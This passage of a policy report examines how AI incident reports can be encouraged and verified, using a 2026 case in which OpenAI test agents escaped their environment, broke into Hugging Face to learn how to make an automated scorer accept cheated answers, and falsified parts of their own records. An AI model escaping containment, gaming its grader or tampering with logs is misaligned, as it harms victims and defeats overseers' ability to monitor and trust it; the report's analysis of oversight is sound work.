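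**Drug side effects.** The WHO began pooling reports of drug side effects from ten countries in 1968, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors, patients and drug companies report to a national agency, which passes the reports to a database in Uppsala, Sweden, that now holds more than 35 million. Combining the agencies' data may reveal side effects too rare to be noticed in any one country.

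Even here, most events go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported. Many doctors were busy or unsure that the drug was to blame, and few were hiding anything. The database is still useful because even a small fraction of a very large number of cases can reveal a danger.

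Harm from chatbots resembles drug side effects more than it resembles a nuclear accident, because users and doctors can see it and many weak reports could add up to a clear pattern. Intrusions by AI agents are rarer and mostly invisible to outsiders, so a system that missed 94% of them might miss every case of a particular fault. A drug agency can also assume that a pill is the same in Norway as in Canada, whereas a developer can change a model overnight, and the version that caused the incidents may be gone before enough reports accumulate.

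### Rewards for members that report

An agreement can make membership worthwhile by giving others' reports only to those that contribute their own. In the third row of the first table, a developer gains 10 by signing and does best by staying silent. If 6 of those 10 came from reading other members' reports, and only contributors could read them, the developer would get 1 by staying silent and 2 by reporting, so it would report.

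Access to the WHO's drug database depends partly on contributing reports. To become a full member, a country must show that it can submit usable reports by sending an initial batch of at least 20, and members can then search the whole database. Similarly, credit bureaus in many countries give borrowers' records only to lenders that supply their own. Every lender has borrowers, so a bureau notices if one sends nothing. It would be harder to tell whether an AI developer was withholding reports, because nobody knows how many incidents a developer should be expected to have. A developer could also qualify for access by sending only trivial reports.

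The main objection to such a club is that excluding a company leaves its users and victims unprotected. An agreement could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors. That would protect more people but make the reserved part less valuable, and so weaken the incentive to contribute.

Members could also receive help when they have an incident. The best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss a deadline, the kind of advance admission that Chayes and Chayes would hope for. The others arranged financial help but didn't rely on it alone. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and Russia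 closed its remaining production in 2000.

In AI incidents, help would be most useful to those with the fewest engineers, such as a small country's health ministry or a hospital with an intruder in its network. A frontier developer needs it much less. OpenAI was already running its own huge search, and it might see outside helpers as a threat to its trade secrets. Offering help could therefore attract victims to an agreement but not the companies that know most about the incidents.

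Governments have more influence over developers when buying their AI systems. They could buy only from companies that had joined an agreement, or require companies to join before selling in their market. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, and every UN member state eventually joined. The restrictions operated alongside the protocol's fund, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The US Defense Department already uses its contracts to require companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

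A buyer can easily check whether a company has signed, but not whether it has reported everything. A contract that rewards the signature alone raises B in the model and leaves p unchanged, so the agreement could fill with members that report nothing. The contract would have to let the government cancel it, or recover money, if it later found a concealed incident. The developer would also have to believe the threat, and it would know that Norway could not easily stop using the best available coding agent. The EU or the United States could make a more believable threat, but foreign companies might then follow that one market's rules without sharing anything with other governments.

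### Starting with a small group

The more an agreement demands, the fewer governments tend to join. Suppose ten governments are negotiating a deadline for reporting incidents. The first would accept a deadline as short as one day, the second two days, and so on up to ten. If all ten must agree, the shortest deadline they can set is ten days, but the five willing to report soonest could agree on five days.

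In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that the most eager countries should start an agreement on their own and admit others later, on the founders' terms. The WHO's drug database grew this way from ten countries, and the world trade system from 23. Michael Gilligan objected in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that wide membership conflicts with demanding duties only if every member must accept the same duty. An agreement could set a reporting deadline of one day for countries with frontier developers and ten days for the rest, but the first group would have to accept the stricter deadline.

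AI declarations fit the trade-off only roughly. At an earlier Paris summit, about 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025). It set broad goals, such as making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". Olson judged in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that it did almost nothing for safety. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that in September 2026, 20 countries supported exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Six governments signed the Paris Call two months later.

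Fewer signed as the declarations became more specific, but the Call still contains so few demands about incidents that they can't fully explain the low number of signatories. Politics is part of the explanation. On the day of the September statement, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United Kingdom refused to sign the 2025 statement, citing national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vagueness can also put countries off. Olson quotes a government spokesperson's complaint that the 2025 statement lacked practical clarity.

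Very small groups can share more sensitive material. Canada and the United Kingdom have agreed to improve their exchange of information on AI security, partly through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reproduces the announcement). Trust between the two governments is high, but neither country is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they may have little first-hand information to share.

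The main objection to starting small with AI is that the governments keenest on sharing incident reports mostly depend on companies in other countries for the facts. The founders of the trade system could exchange tariff cuts because they set their own tariffs. The Paris Call offers a partial solution because developers can join it. A few of its signatories could agree that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would notify an affected government within, say, three days of finding an intrusion, and publish how often they had done so. The US government could still stop its companies from sending some of the details abroad.

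The United Kingdom intends to put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants developers to be open about the risks they discover, and has asked the UK's AI Security Institute to work with industry on international standards, according to Elbalad News' Arabic report *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so even its least willing member would have to accept any reporting deadline.

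## How the accuracy of reports can be assured

Strict deadlines bring reports in sooner, but recipients still have to decide whether to believe them. Most of what outsiders learn about an AI incident comes from the developer, which may be mistaken, may not have investigated, or may have left out something embarrassing. Verification means checking a report in ways that don't depend on trusting its author.

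### What accuracy means

An accurate report has four properties:

- It is true, meaning that events happened as the report describes them.
- It is complete, meaning that nothing the recipient needs is missing. A whole reporting system is complete if companies report every incident the rules cover.
- It is timely, meaning that it arrives while the recipient can still act on it.
- It is comparable, meaning that different companies would classify the same event in the same way, so an authority can add up their reports.

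Speed conflicts with completeness and accuracy. A developer that reports within a day hasn't finished investigating, so its report will leave more out and probably contain more mistakes.

Fixed categories make reports comparable but lose detail. A form with a box for "unauthorised access" records an agent that looks around a statistics server the same way as one that copies patients' records. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of the early 2010s would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme fixes this, but then nobody can compare this year's figures with last year's.

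Classifying an event correctly can also take time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed and the event falls outside the definition. A developer may not know on the first day whether the agent was tricked or acted without instructions.

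### Errors, missed incidents and deliberate omissions

A report can be inaccurate because its author made a mistake, never detected the event, or chose to leave something out.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Hugging Face had to correct how long the intrusion into its systems had lasted | Later corrections, clear definitions |
| Failure to detect | OpenAI didn't notice for weeks that its agent had entered the Medicare portal | Monitoring, searchable logs, reports from victims |
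| Deliberate omission | Uber hid a data breach for a year | Penalties, whistleblowers, outside investigators |

A company may create false evidence to hide an incident, as Uber did after a data breach in 2016. Hackers took data on 57 million of the ride-hailing company's users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a false statement that they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach in November 2017, and in 2022 a jury convicted the former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation.

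Reports can be inaccurate because of honest mistakes or deliberate omissions, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a regulator fines companies for honest mistakes, they will report later and say less. But if it forgives every gap as a mistake, they can safely leave things out. Outsiders often can't tell at first whether a gap is a mistake or deliberate, as was the case in July 2026.

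### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents running on the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The timeline of the incident combines both companies' accounts.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
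| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | | Another alert; staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and repair it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter its systems; it detects them and cuts off their access | |
| 16 July | Publishes a first notice | |
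| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | A new alert about its own systems leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | Confirms that credentials OpenAI has found match its own case | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Discloses its involvement publicly |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion first. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model the agent used. It was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data. According to The Decoder, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement, including the FBI.

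OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own models were responsible for the attack, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It had found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left behind, and when it contacted Hugging Face, the company said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server among its evidence. Neither company could be sure who was responsible from its own evidence alone.

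The earlier warnings didn't reach the leaders who handled the alert on 5 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those leaders did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, or understand what it meant. On 6 July the company reported a flaw in the affected software to its maker, so it was treating the event at least partly as a problem with someone else's product. If a regulator had asked the leaders for a report that day, they could have written an honest one that left out the most important fact.

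OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, had a similar weakness. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. But a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack itself, and the statement did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. OpenAI described those warnings in its technical report five weeks later and accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

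This record doesn't show whether OpenAI left the warnings out on purpose. The people drafting the statement were two days into an investigation and may not have known about them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

### What the outside investigators added

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour, and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

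The main correction in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was to OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had said that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixed on finding a solution to the test, and that they had broken in to get one. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

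Other developers that believed the July account might simply store their test answers more securely. The later account suggests that they should also check whether their agents are trying to deceive the system that grades them.

The two accounts still don't fully match. In its technical report, OpenAI still described the models as trying to find or steal solutions, though its summary of the same day also discussed their efforts to satisfy the scorer. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single true account of an incident involving an agent, partly because people and agents interact in complex ways. Hundreds of agents took part in this incident, and they may not all have acted for the same reason.

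The investigators' work had limits too. OpenAI set the scope and excluded its own response, the earlier incidents in training and its planned fixes. So the account of who knew what at OpenAI, and when, still comes from the company. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without these instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the wording of the task encouraged the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face had published a more technical account in July, with code and evidence from its own systems.

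### Reports that can be corrected

A staged report reduces the conflict between speed and completeness. The developer sends the basic facts within days, states what it doesn't yet know, and adds to the report as it learns more.

OpenAI did something close to this in public. It published a statement on 21 July and added dated updates on 28 July, 29 July and 26 August. In one update, it clarified that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to launch. It also disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. If OpenAI had waited for the full report, its first warning would have come five weeks later.

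But the original text, including the explanation of the motive, is still below the updates, so a reader who skips the links will see only the July version. Corrections also don't reach everyone who repeated the first account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which two and a half were inside its systems. The Decoder's article gives two and a half days for all of the roughly 17,600 actions. A company relying on that figure to check its logs for the same agents could have searched too short a period.

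An authority can avoid some confusion over revised reports by numbering each version, showing what has changed, and sending corrections to everyone who received the earlier one. It can also ask the developer to label each detail as confirmed, suspected or unknown.

Rules differ on whether developers must update their incident reports. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to.

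Staged reporting mainly helps with honest errors. It does nothing about an incident the developer hasn't found, and a developer that wants to hide something can leave it out of every version.

### Common reporting fields

The OECD has tried to make reports comparable across countries. It says it started with 88 possible facts to record about an AI system or an incident, then cut the list to 29, seven of them mandatory, after consulting policymakers and experts. In the foreword to *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, the OECD says that countries can adopt a common approach to reporting while deciding for themselves how to respond.

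A report with only seven mandatory fields is quick for a company to complete and feasible for a small country to process. Companies may leave the other 22 fields blank, especially where the answer would embarrass them. If only a third of reports name the cause of the incident, an analyst can't assume that the other incidents had similar causes.

Two people may also fill in common fields differently for the same incident. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to disagree, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any one of them to the whole database.

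The same event can even belong in two counts. In the US guidance, a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system, and a control incident is one whose source is an AI system. Services Australia would have recorded the Medicare breach as a cybersecurity incident, while OpenAI would have recorded it as a control incident. An authority that added the two counts together would count the breach twice unless both reports had the same reference number.

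A well-designed form can reveal contradictions, such as a discovery date earlier than the event, but a report can be complete and consistent and still be false.

### Fines for false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers that make such statements face the same penalties as for other violations. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption matters for early reports because, without it, a developer could be safer saying nothing until it was certain.

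The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the AI Act's other rules on those models. Because the rule covers incomplete information, developers can also be fined for leaving facts out of an answer, but the Commission must first know enough to ask for the information.

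Regulators can also fine companies for statements that are technically defensible. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had already entered its systems twice.

To prove that a company deliberately left something out of a report, a regulator needs evidence of what the company knew. It could get this from internal messages or witnesses, but usually only after it has become suspicious. Large fines may lead companies' lawyers to write vaguer reports, because vague statements are harder to prove false. A regulator can limit this by asking specific questions, such as whether the AI agent obtained any credentials, and accepting "we don't know yet" as an answer.

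### Preserved logs

Good logs let an investigator check much of a report without relying on anyone's memory. Under the October guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped records that let an investigator reconstruct each agent's actions and reasoning. Developers should also preserve the model, its test environment, and actions that safeguards rejected, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The rejected actions could reveal near misses that had no other visible effect.

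CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a logging guide for federal agencies in August 2026. The baseline for these agencies is that logs should be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a log can still be useless if it arrives late, lacks important details or has unreliable times. Unreliable times are a particular problem with AI agents, because many may run at once on computers whose clocks disagree. A small error can make it look as if one agent copied another when it was the other way round.

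Agents may interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. Under the October guidance, developers should therefore keep agents away from the logs and monitoring systems.

A developer could also prove that nobody had later changed its logs. At the end of each day, it would run them through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code, and deposit the code with an outside body. Changing a single character in the logs would produce a different code. After an incident, an investigator could repeat the calculation and compare the two codes. The outside body would never see the logs, so the deposit would not expose trade secrets or users' conversations.

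A matching code would show only that the logs had not changed since they were deposited. If an agent had falsified its record before then, the code would match the false version. A match also would not show that the developer had logged everything.

Someone also has to read the logs. METR's researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. CISA's guide treats AI output of this kind as derived data that can't replace the original record. The October guidance suggests having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family, since a model from the same family might share the faults of the one under investigation.

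### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can inspect logs and interview staff before anyone suspects an incident. In October 2026 METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. Such an audit is one of the few remedies that can reveal a failure to detect incidents, because the auditor examines the search for incidents as well as its results.

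How much the public learns from an outside investigation depends on the terms of the investigators' access. An auditor may have to withhold the evidence behind its conclusions, as METR did in its redacted assessment of Anthropic. A longer investigation can catch mistakes that a shorter one would miss. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the Hugging Face investigators, then invited them back twice and gave them more data. On the last visit, they discovered that they had misread a term the agents used often, which was part of an agent's name.

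The best evidence on how to choose auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

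METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. Companies that must hire auditors under the White House Accord will choose their own. Gujarat's experience suggests that a government should assign the auditors or have someone recheck their work. Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking a factory's smoke, which anyone with the right equipment can measure, because a second AI auditor needs the same access to the developer's secrets as the first.

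The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents. If developers had a standing duty to admit investigators after a serious incident, they could no longer decide whether an investigation happens, but they would still be the first to know whether an incident had occurred.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%.

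In 82% of the cases in which a whistleblowing employee's name became known, the employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Some whistleblowers stayed anonymous for that reason.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel and to tell them every month what the company has done about their report. The EU's AI Office opened its own anonymous channel in November 2025. An external channel is more useful when managers hide an incident, as some OpenAI employees suggested they did with the wiki hijacking.

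Neither would necessarily have helped with the warnings in May. The team that saw the agents' messages doesn't seem to have thought anyone was hiding anything. The people who knew about the messages worked in a different part of the company from those who needed to know, and an ordinary rule about passing on such observations might have been enough. OpenAI has since promised clearer criteria for escalating them.

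A whistleblower can be wrong or have a grudge, and may have seen only part of what happened. A whistleblower's report is most valuable when it identifies logs that an investigator can request.

### Comparing reports with other lists

An authority can check companies' reports against what victims, journalists and researchers have found. If a hospital says that a company's AI agent entered its network on 3 May and the company has not reported it, the authority can ask the company about that incident.

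This works best when victims can detect intruders themselves. Hugging Face could, but the commercial AI models it first tried to use in its investigation refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A small clinic would be unlikely to manage such an investigation.

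Public databases cover more kinds of harm, but their entries may be wrong, so the AI Incident Database describes its incidents as "alleged" harms or near harms. If an event appears there but not in a company's reports, that is a reason to ask the company about it. An event missing from both may still have happened.

### Estimating unreported incidents

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

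Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, outsiders independently find 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all incidents, then their 60 reports are 30% of the total, which must be 200. In general,

total = (companies' list × outsiders' list) ÷ incidents on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents. An estimated 112 incidents are therefore on neither list. With so few matches, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 85 in either direction, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

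The most doubtful assumption is that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Well-publicised incidents violate it. Outsiders find them through press coverage, and the company reports them because they are already widely known. The wiki incident is one example. Such cases increase the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimate.

The next table shows how large the error can be if 40 incidents were well publicised, 400 were obscure, and each list had the same total as before.

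| | Well publicised | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Reported by companies | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by outsiders | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| On neither list | 10 | 342 | 352 |

The simple calculation still gives 200, less than half the true total of 440. It finds 112 missing incidents when there are really 352.

An analyst could reduce the error by making a separate estimate for each group. For obscure incidents, 40 × 20 ÷ 2 gives the correct figure of 400. But that estimate depends on only two matches. With one match it would be 800, and with three it would be about 267.

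Other problems can make the estimate too high. If companies mostly report failures inside their own tests and outsiders mostly find harm to the public, few incidents will appear in both sets of reports. The overlap will also look too small if an analyst fails to recognise that two entries describe one event, which is more likely when an authority has removed names and dates to protect privacy. The estimate may leave out incidents that outsiders could never find, such as an agent entering a server without leaving a visible trace.

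Even a rough estimate can show that official figures are far too low. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues, 2006) compared several sources on workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan. It estimated that the US national system, which relied on employers' records, missed up to 68% of cases. An AI authority could publish a similar estimate each year, with separate figures for different types of incident.

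### How air measurements exposed a banned gas

The strongest check on a report needs no cooperation from the party that might be hiding something. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, for uses such as making insulating foam by 2010. Governments were reporting almost no production.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues published *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012, and the pattern suggested new production somewhere.

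A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China (*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, 2019). Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies said they used the gas. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their earlier level.

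The scientists didn't need access to Chinese factories or records. However, their measurements could identify only a region, not a company, and the extra emissions went undiscovered for several years. The stations also couldn't locate all of the increase, because large parts of the world had no monitoring nearby.

The method worked because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, so it spreads around the world. Laboratories had also measured it long enough to know what level to expect.

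### What could play that part for AI

Most traces of an AI incident stay on the computers involved, so no single measurement could reveal the worldwide total. Some partial substitutes exist.

Outsiders can measure the behaviour of released models without inside access. For example, researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and record how often it gives dangerous medical advice. If the rate suddenly rises and the developer reports nothing, the developer should explain why it didn't report the change. This method can't be used on unreleased models, which were involved in both the Medicare and Hugging Face cases.

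Researchers can study intrusions by running decoy servers that have no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in is worth investigating. By early 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research had recorded more than eight million attempts on its decoys in about three months and identified eight possible AI agents. A permanent network of decoys could measure whether such attempts were becoming more common, but it would often not show whose agent was responsible. It would also miss an agent looking for something specific, such as Australian spending on skin medicines, because that agent would have no reason to visit a decoy.

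Cloud and network companies hold a third set of records, which can sometimes show where traffic came from without relying on the developer or the victim. But giving a government routine access to these records would expose much innocent activity, so investigators would need to ask about particular events.

A more limited option is a clearing house to which victims send traces of an attack, such as server names and stolen credentials. Every large developer would have to search its records for these traces within a day or two and say whether it found a match. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server and credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, so such a search might have connected the two companies before 20 July. The method works only if the victim notices the attack and the developer searches honestly. But to hide a match, a developer would have to give a false answer to a specific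 question, knowing that the victim already had some of the evidence.
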